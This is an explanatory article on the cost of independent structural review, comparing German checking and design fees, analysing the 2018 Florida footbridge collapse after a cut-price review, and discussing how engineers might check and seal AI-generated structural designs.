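For many buildings, German states require an engineer who took no part in the design to check the structural calculations, and they set the fee for this check in a public table. A separate federal table gives guide fees for structural design. For an ordinary building, the checking fee is about 10–13% of the design fee, whereas a second reading of a mammogram costs about as much as the first.

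The two tables were written for human designs, but they still help in judging the cost of reviewing AI work because they give prices for serious review in a profession where a missed error can kill people.

### Who may check a design

The building ministers of the German states share model rules, Bauministerkonferenz's *Muster-Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure und Prüfsachverständigen nach § 85 Abs. 2 MBO* (2012), but each state passes its own rules. Bavaria's are in Bayerisches Staatsministerium des Innern's *Verordnung über die Prüfingenieure, Prüfämter und Prüfsachverständigen im Bauwesen* (2007), an ordinance known as PrüfVBau. Under PrüfVBau, a checking engineer (Prüfingenieur) works for the building authority. In some cases the building's owner hires the checker instead, but cannot give them instructions.

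A checker needs a degree in civil engineering and at least ten years of relevant experience, including five years preparing structural calculations. Applicants must also show above-average ability as engineers, and an examination committee may test them. Anyone who fails can retake the test only twice. Recognition ends at age 70.

Checkers may not take on a project if they, their staff or their business partners have already worked on it, for example as designer or contractor. They also may not have a commercial interest in products or supplies connected with their work. They must carry insurance of at least €500,000 per incident for injuries and at least another €500,000 per incident for property damage and financial losses.

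The ordinance also lets checkers use only permanent employees of their own office as helpers, and only as many as they can fully supervise. The state can withdraw recognition from a checker who takes on too much work to do it properly. A similar limit might help wherever one professional signs off on hundreds of AI drafts a day.

Each state's building code specifies which buildings need an independent check. Larger buildings generally do, and small houses are often exempt. Schüßler-Plan, which sells these checks, writes in *Independent inspection of structures* that "almost every construction project" needs one. Some engineers would like fewer independent checks, and *Qualifications and internal checks versus independent proof of structural design* (2017) describes an intense debate about how far a design firm's internal checks could replace them.

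### How a check proceeds

The designer submits the structural calculations and accompanying drawings. The checker must then establish that the calculations are complete and correct. Bavaria recognises checkers separately for concrete and masonry, for metal, and for timber, so a checker whose specialism doesn't cover an important and difficult part of the building must bring in a colleague. If the checker doubts the assumptions about the soil, a ground specialist has to look at them.

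The checker marks corrections on the documents. In LBV Brandenburg's *Muster Prüfbericht Standsicherheit*, another German state's template for the final report, the checker declares the documents correct subject to these marks and a numbered list of remarks. The designer therefore doesn't have to resubmit everything because of one wrong dimension.

In Germany, the checker reviews the calculations in full and then inspects a sample of the structure on the building site. LBV Brandenburg's *Muster Überwachungsbericht Bauausführung Standsicherheit*, the matching template for site visits, has space to list the parts inspected and any defects. For some defects, the builder must submit a proposed repair with supporting calculations and wait for approval before starting work.

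For most structures, the checker can follow the designer's calculations and test the important results with simpler ones. This is much harder when the results come from a computer model of a complicated three-dimensional structure, because the checker sees the software's inputs and outputs but not the steps between them. The checker may then have to build a separate model and compare the results. PrüfVBau's *Höhe der Vergütung*, the part of the ordinance that sets the payments, allows an extra charge of up to three-quarters of the base fee for this, but only where no other method of checking would work.

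### The fee for an ordinary building

Both fee tables start from a chargeable value, which is the part of the construction cost used to calculate the fee. The federal rules, *Verordnung über die Honorare für Architekten- und Ingenieurleistungen* (HOAI; Bundesregierung, 2021), set this at 55% of the cost of the building's construction plus 10% of the cost of technical installations such as heating. A building with €609,000 of construction and €152,000 of installations has a chargeable value of about €350,000.

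Bavaria divides structures into five classes by difficulty. Class 3 is average and includes ordinary frame buildings whose stability an engineer can prove with simple formulas. For a class 3 structure with a chargeable value of €350,000, PrüfVBau's *Gebührentafel und Honorartafel in Euro* sets a base fee of €3,497 for checking the calculations. Checking the drawings adds half of that, €1,748.50. The total is €5,245.50 with 19% value added tax, or €4,408 without it.

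HOAI also has five levels of difficulty. For average difficulty and the same chargeable value, the design fee is €33,776 to €42,125 before tax. The checking fee of €4,408 before tax is therefore 10.5% to 13.1% of the design fee. Including tax in the checking fee but not in the design fee would raise this to 12.5–15.5%.

The two chargeable values sometimes differ. Bavaria uses the federal definition for unusual buildings, but PrüfVBau's *Anrechenbare Bauwerte und Bauwerksklassen* requires a flat rate per cubic metre for common types such as housing, offices and schools. The Bavarian rate for housing was €98 in 2005 and rises each year with building prices. Berlin uses a similar system, and its building department's *Tabelle der fortgeschriebenen anrechenbaren Bauwerte je Kubikmeter Brutto-Rauminhalt* (Senatsverwaltung für Stadtentwicklung, Bauen und Wohnen, 2026) gives a current rate of €228.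 At that rate, €350,000 corresponds to about 1,500 cubic metres, the size of a small block of flats.

If a federal value based on the actual costs of such a block were a fifth above the flat-rate one, the design fee would be higher and the ratio would fall to 9–11%. If it were a fifth below, the ratio would be 12–16%. The difference in definitions therefore affects the ratio, but doesn't change its rough size.

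### Calculations and drawings separately

The design fee also pays for work that the checker doesn't repeat, such as working with the architect to compare possible structures. HOAI assigns 30% of the fee to the permit phase, in which the designer prepares the calculations for approval, and 40% to the detailed drawings.

| Part of the work | Checking fee before tax | Design fee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
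| Calculations | €2,939 | €10,133–12,638 | 23–29% |
| Detailed drawings | €1,469 | €13,510–16,850 | 9–11% |
| Whole structural design | €4,408 | €33,776–42,125 | 10–13% |

The ratio for calculations is close to the 27% that OpenAI's researchers measured for office tasks, probably by coincidence. The ratio is also somewhat too high, because the designer has already done part of the thinking in earlier phases.

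The right ratio depends on what the AI does. If it only prepares the permit calculations, checking them costs about a quarter as much as the work the AI replaces. If it could take over the whole structural design, 10–13% would be the better figure.

### Larger and harder buildings

The next table repeats the comparison for a building with a chargeable value of €5 million and for structures in the highest class of difficulty. That class includes many shell roofs, and towers whose vibrations need study.

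| Chargeable value and difficulty | Checking fee before tax | Design fee | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €350,000, average | €4,408 | €33,776–42,125 | 10.5–13.1% |
| €350,000, very high | €7,347 | €49,335–51,992 | 14.1–14.9% |
| €5 million, average | €36,996 | €271,781–338,962 | 10.9–13.6% |
| €5 million, very high | €61,664 | €396,983–418,359 | 14.7–15.5% |
| €5 million, very high, with a separate computer model | €92,496 | €396,983–418,359 | 22.1–23.3% |

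Size makes almost no difference to the ratio, because both fees grow with the building's value at nearly the same rate. North Rhine-Westphalia publishes the formula behind its own checking fees in its *Gebührentafel*:

fee = B × (cost of the building's shell / 511.29)^0.8

B depends on the difficulty class, and €511.29 is 1,000 old German marks. Doubling the cost multiplies the fee by 2^0.8, an increase of 74%. Fees in Bavaria's table rise at the same rate but are based on a different measure of cost. Design fees under the HOAI rise by about 72% when the cost doubles.

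Difficulty has a larger effect on the checking fee relative to the design fee. From the lowest difficulty class to the highest, the checking fee for a €350,000 building more than triples, while the design fee only about doubles. This may be because a checker can follow the calculation for a simple beam line by line but has to think through a shell roof almost from the beginning. A separate computer model raises the checking fee further, to nearly a quarter of the whole design fee.

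Checking is cheapest when a design is reused. If one order covers several buildings with the same calculations, the checking fee is 90% lower for each building after the first. The design fee is 50% lower for the first four repeats, 60% lower for the next three and 90% lower after that. For ten identical €350,000 buildings, the checks would cost €8,375 and the designs €148,614 to €185,350, so checking would cost about 5% as much as design.

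A state testing office can also approve a standard design once for use at many sites. The approval normally lasts up to five years and can be renewed. The office charges double its usual hourly fee, but the cost per building can still be low if enough buildings use the design.

### What designers really charge

Design offices can charge less than the federal fee table. Its minimum and maximum fees were binding until 2021 and have since been only guidance, according to INGBW (2026), the magazine of Baden-Württemberg's chamber of engineers. But checkers may not give discounts, and in Bavaria a checker working for an owner risks a fine of up to €500,000 for giving one.

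Kling Consult's *Gemeinsame Stellungnahme*, a draft letter from structural design offices to their trade association, cites an analysis of 34 public tenders in which the median discount was 35%. At that discount, designing the €350,000 building would cost €21,954 to €27,381, and the check would cost 16–20% of that. The offices are campaigning for higher fees, and public tenders may not be typical of private work, so the true discount could well be smaller.

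The letter also cites a government report that recommends raising the guide fees by 29.4%. The table's rates date from 2013, according to the Bundesarchitektenkammer's *Honorarordnung für Architekten und Ingenieure novellieren* (2025), an entry in the federal lobbying register. If careful design costs as much as the higher fees, the ratio falls to 8–10%.

Low design fees may also make checking harder. An office that agrees to a 35% discount on its fee has less time to find its own mistakes, so more of them may reach the checker, whose basic fee stays the same. Cheap AI drafts can shift work to reviewers in the same way.

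### Fees and hours

A fee ratio is only a rough guide to the ratio of hours worked. Berlin pays checkers €124 an hour for work outside the fee table. If that rate includes tax, as Bavaria's does, the €5,245.50 fee would pay for about 42 hours, or roughly one week of an engineer's time. Before tax, the rate would be about €104. If a design office charged an average of €80 an hour because junior staff did much of the work, the guide fee would pay for 422 to 527 hours. Checking would then take 8–10% as many hours as design.

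The actual hours could be quite different. A checker earns the same fee whether a check takes 20 hours or 60, so under the fee table checkers can't compete on price but still earn more per hour by working faster. Bavaria requires checkers to record the time they spend on every job. A published summary of those records would be much better evidence of the hours than the fees are.

The ratio is also low because the checker receives calculations that a qualified engineer has prepared, put in a familiar order and presumably already checked for mistakes. If errors or later changes require new calculations amounting to more than a twentieth of the original, the checker can normally charge for them in proportion. Submissions with many errors therefore cost more to check, even under a fixed fee table.

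An AI design might also arrive in good order, but the checker could not assume that an engineer had thought through each step. If the checker had to build a separate model even for the ordinary €350,000 building, at the full surcharge, the fee before tax would rise to €6,612. That would be 16–20% of the guide fee for the design, or 24–30% of a design fee with the 35% discount.

Where a German building needs an independent check, it needs one whether a person or an AI designs it, so both sides of the cost comparison include the check. If AI did the whole design for free and the ordinary check remained, the cost would fall from at least €38,184 to €4,408, a factor of about 8.7. Saving money this way would be risky, because the independent check now follows the designer's own check and would become the only one.

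### How many errors the checks find

There is little evidence on how many errors these checks catch. *Practical examples of successful design review*, by Brehm, Wetzel and colleagues, calls human error the major cause of structural collapse and design review the most effective way to remove such errors from a design. It supports this with examples of successful reviews, which can't show how often reviews fail.

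Werkle and Bock (1996), in *Fehlerquellen bei der Modellbildung und Ergebnisinterpretation*, discuss errors that German checking engineers found in designs made with finite-element software, which divides a structure into many small pieces to calculate the forces in it. They warn that engineers who use the software as a black box, without the necessary knowledge, often make mistakes. Their cases show that independent checkers catch errors of this kind, but the collection would not include errors that the checkers also missed.

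In *Forschungsprojekt Tragwerk-FMEA*, Dietz, Jahn and colleagues surveyed checking engineers about the most common design errors and used the answers to develop a method for preventing them. Their short report gives no error rates either.

Data is lacking partly because structural errors can stay hidden. Arup's *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority* notes that a flawed building may stand for years until an exceptional storm or earthquake exposes the fault. An engineer can repeat a mistake throughout a career without finding out. Even when someone discovers an error, the firms involved usually keep it confidential.

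The aerospace industry has better records because it tests its products before and after launch. The Aerospace Corporation (2015) examined 170 design errors that passed review and appeared later in factory tests or in orbit, and concluded that most should have been found earlier. In 60% of cases, a main reason was that the review team lacked people with the right expertise, and in 30% the reviewers failed to notice faults in a finished analysis. These percentages cover only the errors that reviewers missed, so they can't be used to calculate the share that reviewers catch, but they support Germany's strict entry requirements for checkers.

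Even without knowing what share of errors a check catches, one can calculate how many it must prevent to be worth its price. The €4,408 fee is about 0.6% of the €761,000 cost of the ordinary building. If a serious error would cost €100,000 to repair after construction, the check pays for itself by preventing one such error in every 23 buildings. If the error would cause a collapse costing €10 million, preventing one in about 2,300 buildings is enough.

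Independent checks may also prevent errors, not only find them. Arup suggests that designers feel more accountable when they send their calculations to an independent checker, which could make them avoid some mistakes. But a designer under pressure may instead leave mistakes for the checker to find.

### Britain and the United States

British rules for highway structures require a more independent checker as the structure gets more complex. A colleague of the designer can check a simple bridge, while a harder one needs a separate team in the same firm. *Design Check Liability* explains that the most complex structures, such as moving bridges, need a checker from outside the designer's organisation. Spans of 20 and 50 metres are guidelines for separating the categories. They come from the Merrison Committee, which the government set up after a steel bridge collapsed during construction in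 Wales in 1970.

In Germany the official checker is always independent, and a more complex structure mainly raises the fee. The British system saves money on simple bridges, but an engineer who checks a close colleague's work may share the same assumptions or hesitate to object.

In the United States, independent peer review is mostly limited to unusual or especially important structures. The country has no public fee table like Germany's, so the parties negotiate the price and there is no comparable ratio. They may also negotiate how much the reviewer will check. A new footbridge in Florida collapsed in 2018 after an independent check with a reduced scope.

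## The bridge collapse in Florida after a reduced independent check

On 15 March 2018, a half-built footbridge at Florida International University in Miami fell onto a busy road and killed six people. The engineering firm Louis Berger had certified the design after an independent check that left out the joint that failed. The firm had first offered to do the check for $110,000, then agreed to $61,000. AI played no part in the project, but the case shows what can happen when companies bargain down the price of a required review.

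The fullest account is the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019).

### What the joint had to carry

The university hired a builder, MCM, which hired FIGG Bridge Engineers to design the bridge. Most truss bridges are steel and have two parallel frames, one on each side. FIGG designed a concrete bridge with a single row of struts down the middle, joining the walkway to a concrete roof. The investigators found no other bridge like it. If one strut or joint failed, nothing else could take over its load.

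Near the north end, a strut called member 11 leaned at about 32 degrees to the walkway and carried much of the span's weight towards the pier. A leaning strut pushes sideways as well as down, and at this angle the sideways push is about 1.6 times the downward one. The builder cast the strut on top of the hardened walkway, which left a seam between them. In the design calculations, only friction and the steel bars crossing the seam stopped the foot of the strut from sliding towards the end of the bridge.

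The strength of the joint depends on how much force the bars can take and how hard the strut presses down on the seam. The design code then reduces the total by a tenth for safety:

strength = 0.9 × (force in the bars + downward force on the seam).

### How FIGG got it wrong

FIGG calculated that the sideways push on the joint was 978 kips (a kip is 1,000 pounds of force) and that its strength was 0.9 × (288 + 1,233), or 1,369 kips, so it seemed to have plenty of strength to spare.

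After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each modelled the bridge with different software. They found a sideways push of 1,806 to 1,846 kips, nearly twice FIGG's figure. The agency recalculated the joint's strength as 0.9 × (288 + 967), or 1,130 kips. Under the design code, the joint needed about 1.6 times the strength it had.

FIGG overestimated the joint's strength by misapplying a safety margin. Designers usually assume that a structure weighs more than it does, which is cautious when they calculate the load. But extra weight also presses the seam together and adds friction, so the same assumption makes the joint look stronger than it is. FIGG increased the weight by 25% in this part of the calculation and also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there.

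The error in the load was larger. FIGG had four computer models of the bridge, and the one for the finished structure gave a sideways push of 1,990 kips. FIGG used a much lower result from another model, and the NTSB could not determine why.

The downward force of 1,233 kips, however, came from the model that gave the high sideways push. A strut at this angle that presses down with 1,233 kips must push sideways with about 1,990. FIGG therefore combined the high downward force, which made the joint look stronger, with a low sideways force from a different model. A checker with a pocket calculator could have noticed that the two numbers were inconsistent. At first the main span stood alone, without the tower and second span that FIGG might have said would help to hold the strut in place in the finished bridge.

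### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February 2018, workers removed the temporary supports and the span carried its own weight for the first time. They heard a loud crack and found damage at the foot of a strut called member 11. On 10 March, a crew moved the 950-ton span into place over the road, then loosened two steel rods inside the strut that had strengthened it for the move. The damage got much worse, and some cracks grew to over 16 millimetres wide, more than 40 times the width that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

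The builder and the firm inspecting the work sent photographs to FIGG, whose engineers replied repeatedly that the cracks were not a safety issue. FIGG decided to tighten the rods again, expecting this to return the span to its earlier condition. Tightening them pressed the seam together but also pushed the strut sideways 1.6 times as hard. On the morning of 15 March, the inspecting firm asked for an independent review of the repair plan before work began. The crew went ahead that day with most of the road's lanes open, and the span fell just after they tightened the rods.

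### How the fee fell

Florida required an independent check because the bridge was of a new and complex type. FIGG had planned to have another of its own offices do the check and had included nothing in its price for an outside firm. In June 2016, state officials told FIGG that the reviewer had to be a separate company. Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000.

Louis Berger told FIGG by email that its price was for a very thorough check with independent models and that a lower fee might mean less effort, but it asked for a chance to make a final offer. The next day, FIGG wrote back that the fee was now $61,000 for the same scope. Louis Berger agreed, and also shortened its schedule from ten weeks to seven. The fee had fallen by 45%, to just under the lowest rival bid. German checking engineers are not allowed to give discounts, so they could not have lowered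 their fee to win the work.

Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge and calculated the forces in its struts. He did not check the joints or the stages of construction, including the one in which the main span would stand alone. He told the investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints at the start, but that he and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money for it.

The companies later disagreed about what the contract covered. *The Florida International University Tragedy*, an article in the construction trade magazine ENR, reports that the US Labor Department believed FIGG had ordered a check of the final design only. FIGG replied that the contract didn't exclude the construction stages. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the scope, and state rules required a check of those stages in any case.

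The lower fee probably restricted the review more than the shorter schedule did. The review of the main structure was due on 5 October 2016, but Louis Berger certified it four months late, on 10 February 2017.

### What the certificate implied

In the February certificate, Louis Berger's engineer declared that independent review had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. Anyone who relied on the certificate would have assumed he had checked the joints and the construction stages. If the state had required him to list what he had checked, it would have been obvious, at almost no extra cost, that he had checked neither.

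Louis Berger was not qualified to give the certificate either. For complex concrete bridges, Florida requires a reviewing firm to employ at least three licensed engineers, each with five years' experience designing such bridges. The state had rejected Louis Berger's application in 2013, but the state's website listed the firm as qualified because of a technical error. Louis Berger cited the website when it assured FIGG that it was qualified, and neither FIGG nor the state checked further. In December 2016, two months before it certified the main structure, the firm also lost its qualification for simpler bridges because some of its engineers had left, according to GlobeSt's *NTSB* (2019).

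The NTSB counted 37 other reviewers of the plans from the university, the state, the county and the federal government, including outside consultants. According to draft minutes of a June 2016 meeting, state engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to sideways forces at the joints during construction. But the state did no calculations of its own, and it later pointed out that the project required an independent firm to verify the design.

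### Would a fuller check have found the error?

The NTSB concluded only that the collapse "might have been prevented" if the state had required a qualified reviewer to check every joint. This caution is reasonable because FIGG's own engineers had checked and signed the calculations. The investigators also knew which joint had failed, while a reviewer in 2016 would have had to find it among eleven in the main span.

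A partial check of the right joint could also have passed it. The table shows the sideways load as a percentage of the joint's strength, so anything above 100% fails.

| Sideways load | With FIGG's strength (1,369 kips) | With the corrected strength (1,130 kips) |
|---|---|---|
| 978 kips (used in FIGG's design) | 71% | 87% |
| 1,835 kips (one of the investigators' models) | 134% | 162% |
| 1,990 kips (FIGG's unused result) | 145% | 176% |

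A reviewer who calculated the load independently would have rejected the joint, even using FIGG's inflated strength. Correcting only the strength would still have led to approval. Carefully reading the designer's calculations therefore cannot replace recalculating the important numbers.

Louis Berger's engineer already had his own model. To find the fault, he would have had to compare the forces it calculated with the strength of the joints and repeat the analysis for the main span alone. He told the investigators that analysing the construction stages would have taken much more time than the agreed fee allowed.

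If he had done that work, the answer would have been clear. The investigators' four models agreed to within about 2%, so the result hardly depends on the choice of software. He would also have had several chances to notice a problem, because the investigators calculated that four of the eleven joints were too weak. The worst was at the other end of the span, where the load was more than twice the calculated strength, but thicker concrete around that joint kept it from failing first. FIGG's final calculations did not check the strength of three joints.

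A qualified engineer who checked all the joints would therefore very probably have found at least one serious fault. ENR's *How Berger's Peer Review Role Figures In Potential Bridge Collapse Settlement* quotes a similar finding by OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, that a check of the intermediate stage could have revealed the weakness. FIGG might have dismissed the warning, as it dismissed the cracks, but the reviewer could then have refused to sign the certificate.

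### What the saving cost

Louis Berger's final fee was $49,000 lower than its first bid. The difference was about 0.4% of the $11.4 million federal grant that paid for the bridge and other work nearby.

US government agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the six deaths amount to $60 million, and the extra $49,000 is worth spending if it prevents one such collapse in about 1,200 projects. The full $110,000 is worth spending if it prevents one in about 545. Counting the ten people injured, the lost span and the cost of a replacement would lower both break-even rates. For a type of bridge that nobody had built before, the chance of a fatal design error was probably well above either rate.

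The companies that negotiated the fee faced less risk than the public. The builder paid for the check and FIGG chose the reviewer, but five of the six people who died were in vehicles under the bridge. Lawsuits can shift some of the loss to the companies. In August 2019, lawyers for the victims told ENR that Louis Berger was the only defendant that had not yet agreed to settlement terms, although it had only reviewed the design and had left the project months before the collapse.

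Fines were a much weaker incentive. According to *FIGG Bridge Engineers*, a page of ENR's coverage of the company, OSHA proposed fines totaling $86,658 for five contractors. That was less than Louis Berger's first bid for the review.

### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made 11 recommendations. It asked Florida to require reviewers of complex bridges to check the forces at every joint and to prove their qualifications before certifying a design. It also asked the state to have the road closed and the span fully supported as soon as anyone finds structural cracks during construction.

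These changes would make it harder for a reviewer to quietly leave out the joints, but they have gaps. In its summary, the NTSB says its recommendations also cover the construction stages, but the formal recommendation on the scope of reviews mentions only the joints. None of the 11 recommendations covers the price of a review or who chooses the reviewer. A designer can still ask for bids and hire the cheapest qualified firm, which then has to do more checks for the same fee.

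ASCE's *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary on the recommendations by a committee of American civil engineers, stresses the need to define each party's role and responsibilities.

In July 2019, Florida passed a law that requires the state to check that the design of any transport project on, over or under state roads meets its design standards, whoever pays for the project. State engineers had already reviewed the university's plans without doing calculations, so the law will help catch errors like FIGG's only if the engineers now calculate the loads themselves.

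## AI-generated building designs and the engineer who must seal them

AI systems can now turn a written description of a building's frame into a computer model and calculate the forces in it, which is some of the work that FIGG got wrong in Florida. In the United States, a licensed engineer must still approve the finished structural design of most buildings larger than an ordinary house by putting a seal on it. Under professional rules, that engineer should also have directed the design from the start, so sealing an AI design can take longer than reading it.

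### What AI does in design offices

Engineers use AI mostly early in a project, when changes are cheap. Two engineers from the firm IMEG describe an in-house tool in *Practical applications of AI in engineering design* (Consulting-Specifying Engineer). It compares column spacings, floor thicknesses and framing materials, and estimates the cost and carbon emissions of each option. *Transforming Structural Engineering* (Dane and Naser, 2025) describes a similar tool that also sizes beams and columns. At the time, only a few firms had such software.

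Dane and Naser explain that an engineer can also give AI a list of reinforcing bars and the fabricator's drawings and get a first cross-check in seconds. They call this "nowhere near a complete review", but it shows the engineer where to look and roughly how long the full review will take.

Gallagher (2026), in *AI Can Draw Blueprints Now*, tested 13 AI models and found that even the best ones from the spring of 2026 produced crude drawings. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, could produce permit-quality drawings of simple buildings with skilled guidance. These were architectural drawings, which don't have to show every steel bar and bolt. Сизов (2026), in *Новий стартап зі штучним інтелектом може створювати креслення*, reports the startup Blueprints AI's own claim that its product can produce permit-ready architectural drawings within minutes.

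### Tests of AI on structural analysis

AI can model ordinary frames quite reliably if engineers have broken the job into small steps for it. In *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, Geng, Franklin and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of ten irregular building frames to a system in which separate AI agents handle the floors, columns, supports and loads. They ran each frame ten times and counted a run as correct only if the results they compared were within 1% of those from a model built by hand. The system got 90% of the runs right. On average, a run took about three minutes and cost about $0.19.

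GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to write the whole input file in a single attempt, got none right. The strict file format caused much of the problem, since the analysis program could open only 4% of GPT-5.4's files. But the models also made mistakes about the building, as when GPT-5.4 left out the floor in all five bays of a row where only three should have been open.

An AI-generated structural model can look convincing and still be wrong. In *StructureClaw*, Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI models on 50 standard tasks, three times each. With general tools, the AI produced a structural model in 87% of runs but completed only 22% of runs without any error. So about three in four of the structural models an engineer would have received came from a run with an error. With tools and instructions written for structural work, 82.9% of runs succeeded.

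The success rate fell to 53.2% when the AI worked from images or drawing files. It usually recognised the type of structure but often got the supports, loads or connections wrong. *AECV-Bench* (2026) similarly found that AI models read the text in drawings well but struggled with graphic symbols, such as those for doors and windows.

There is less evidence on whether AI designs comply with building codes. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that proposes a design, checks it and adjusts the sizes. The system covers five types of simple flat structure and two design standards, and it cannot repair a bad layout. Registered engineers have not yet compared its designs with human ones in a blind test. *Can AI Co-Design Structures?* (Block, 2026) describes an AI agent that builds and edits early-stage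 models on request, but the results are preliminary.

The best models of late 2026 probably do better than the older ones in these tests. Generating a draft is already so cheap that its cost hardly matters. The tests did not measure how long an engineer needs to confirm that a given draft is correct.

### Responsible charge

American engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge". The National Society of Professional Engineers defines this as being active in the work "from conception to completion" and making or supervising the engineering decisions. An engineer who only reviews finished documents does not meet this definition.

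The society has adjusted this standard to normal practice before. In a 1986 case, a chief engineer had no time to review plans in detail but sealed them because he trusted his staff. NSPE's ethics board called this unethical, and many engineers objected that large firms worked this way. In 1990 the board clarified that engineers may seal other people's plans if they direct the work and review it "in some detail".

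A later NSPE case is closer to that of an engineer who receives a finished AI design. A public agency decided how to repair its underground pipes and hired a firm to draw the plans. The firm's engineer was qualified to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the decisions and did not have the data on the pipes' condition. The board concluded that it would be unethical for the engineer to seal the drawings.

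State law can be less strict than the society's definition. Utah's rules, reproduced by Counsel Stack, let an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer, or by someone exempt from licensing, after a thorough review and any necessary corrections. The rules don't mention AI. An AI is presumably not a "person exempt from licensure", so an engineer sealing an AI-generated design would probably have to argue that they had prepared it themselves, using the AI as a tool.

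The requirement to direct the work adds to the cost of using AI, but it also makes the review quicker, because an engineer who chose the column layout and the loads already knows the reasons for them. An engineer who first sees the finished design has to work out those reasons, and may never learn which alternatives the AI rejected.

### An engineer who used AI twice

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* examines the case of an environmental engineer who used AI in writing a report on a pollutant and designing changes to a groundwater system. The engineer's mentor, who used to check such work, had just retired.

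The engineer reviewed the report carefully, checked key facts against journal articles and searched the web for copied phrases. The client asked only for minor edits. The board considered the engineer's review sufficient but still found the work partly unethical, because the engineer had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and had not cited technical sources.

The engineer gave the design documents only a cursory review before sealing them. The client then found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required. The board did not object to using AI for the design, but it found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge and had acted unethically by sealing the documents. It also decided that engineers have no duty to tell clients about AI use unless the contract requires it, though it encouraged them to do so.

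The board did not apply its definition of responsible charge evenly. It accepted the report largely because the engineer had checked it well afterwards, although such a review is supposed to be insufficient under that definition. For the design, it wrote that an engineer should set the guidelines and constraints for an AI, as for an intern, and then challenge the output. It is therefore unclear whether a very thorough review of the finished design would have been enough. The decision does establish that AI work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, so an engineer can't justify a quick look by citing the quality of the software.

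*Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026), from the research arm of an association of American engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 engineers, clients, insurers, regulators and others. It advises engineers to stay involved throughout the design and to know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. It also recommends recording why they accepted or rejected the AI's assumptions, though not every exchange with the software. Some clients have begun to put rules on AI into their contracts.

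NCSEA, a council of American structural engineers' associations, compares an AI's mistakes to those of an intern or junior engineer, for which the supervising engineer is already responsible. It expects lawsuits over unsafe AI designs. It does not estimate how many hours a proper review takes.

### A hand calculation for Sleipner A

Engineers dealt with convincing but wrong computer results long before language models. On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord near Stavanger while its builders were lowering it into the water for a test. Everyone on board escaped, but the loss was about $700 million.

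The base was a cluster of tall hollow cells. Seawater filled the small gaps where three cells met and pressed on the walls around them. The designers had calculated the forces with finite-element software, but divided these walls into pieces that were too large and badly shaped. As a result, the calculated shear force, which tends to slice through a wall near its supports, was about 47% too low. The steel bars meant to strengthen the corners were also too short.

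A simple calculation could have exposed the wrong force. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, which presses with roughly 650 kilonewtons (kN) on each square metre. (One kilonewton is about the weight of 100 kilograms.) If a strip of wall one metre high spans four metres between its supports, the total load on it is 650 × 4, or 2,600 kN, and each support must resist half, or 1,300 kN. A result 47% too low would be about 690 kN. That would be wrong however refined the software was, because the two supports together would resist only about half of the load.

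A week of such calculations at $150 an hour would cost $6,000. That is worth paying if the calculations prevent one loss of this size in about 117,000 projects.

### How to review an AI-designed frame

An engineer might have to review a frame like one that Geng and colleagues describe, which is up to three storeys high and has 20 floor slabs, each carrying 10 kN per square metre.

The engineer should begin with the loads and assumptions. Software can compare the loads in the model with those in the building code, but it can't account for a tenant's plan to fill a room with filing cabinets unless someone supplies that information. After settling the loads, the engineer can add them up as a quick test of the model. The 20 slabs have a total area of 564 square metres, so the supports must carry 5,640 kN, not counting the weight of the frame. If the AI omits the load on even the smallest slab,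 the total will be 225 kN too low. Omitted loads were one of the two main errors that Geng and colleagues found.

Checking the total would not reveal the other main error, giving part of the frame the wrong section. If the AI gives a column the properties of a beam, the supports still carry 5,640 kN in total, but the column has only a fifteenth of its correct bending stiffness in its weaker direction.

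Next, the engineer traces the load path, the route each force takes to the ground. Software can easily find an unattached beam, but the engineer has to judge whether the route makes sense, including what stops the building from swaying and what would happen if one part failed. Geng and colleagues' system cannot yet model the walls or diagonal braces that many buildings rely on to resist wind, so an engineer using it would have to design those separately.

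The engineer should then size a few important beams and columns by hand. For a beam with a load of w per metre and a span of L, resting freely on two supports, the largest bending moment is

M = wL² / 8.

Suppose a beam spans eight metres and supports a strip of floor three metres wide. At 10 kN per square metre, including safety margins, the load on the beam is 30 kN per metre and the maximum bending moment is 30 × 8² / 8, or 240 kN-metres. If the AI's result is 120, it has probably given the beam half the floor area it should carry. A rough calculation won't reveal an error of 10%, but an error that small is less likely to make a building collapse.

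A separate computer model can catch smaller errors, such as a column with the wrong section. Software can build this second model from a written description for a few cents, but the engineer should write that description from the architect's plans and the agreed loads. If both models are built from the same mistaken description, they will give the same wrong answer.

The engineer needs to check the connections separately, as the Florida collapse showed. A program can calculate the strength of a standard bolted joint once it has the right forces. An unusual joint is expensive to review because the engineer has to work out how forces pass through it at each stage of construction and in the finished building.

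Finally, the drawings have to match the calculations, because the builder works from the drawings. Comparing hundreds of beam sizes is tedious for a person but suits software, especially if both documents come from the same digital model. Automatic comparison is less reliable with scanned drawings because of the weaknesses that *AECV-Bench* found. The engineer still has to look for errors that appear in both documents, such as bars that are too short.

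### An estimate of the hours

Measured times for this kind of review are hard to find, so the hours below are assumptions. They are for an ordinary three-storey steel office building whose structural design would take an engineer 150 hours without AI, from choosing the layout to finishing the drawings. In the last column, software does the easy parts of each step.

| Task | Hours, engineer alone | Hours, with software |
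|---|---|---|
| Directing the AI | 10 | 10 |
| Loads and assumptions | 4 | 3 |
| Load path | 4 | 4 |
| Hand calculations | 6 | 6 |
| Separate computer model | 12 | 4 |
| Connections | 12 | 8 |
| Drawings against calculations | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 60 | 39 |

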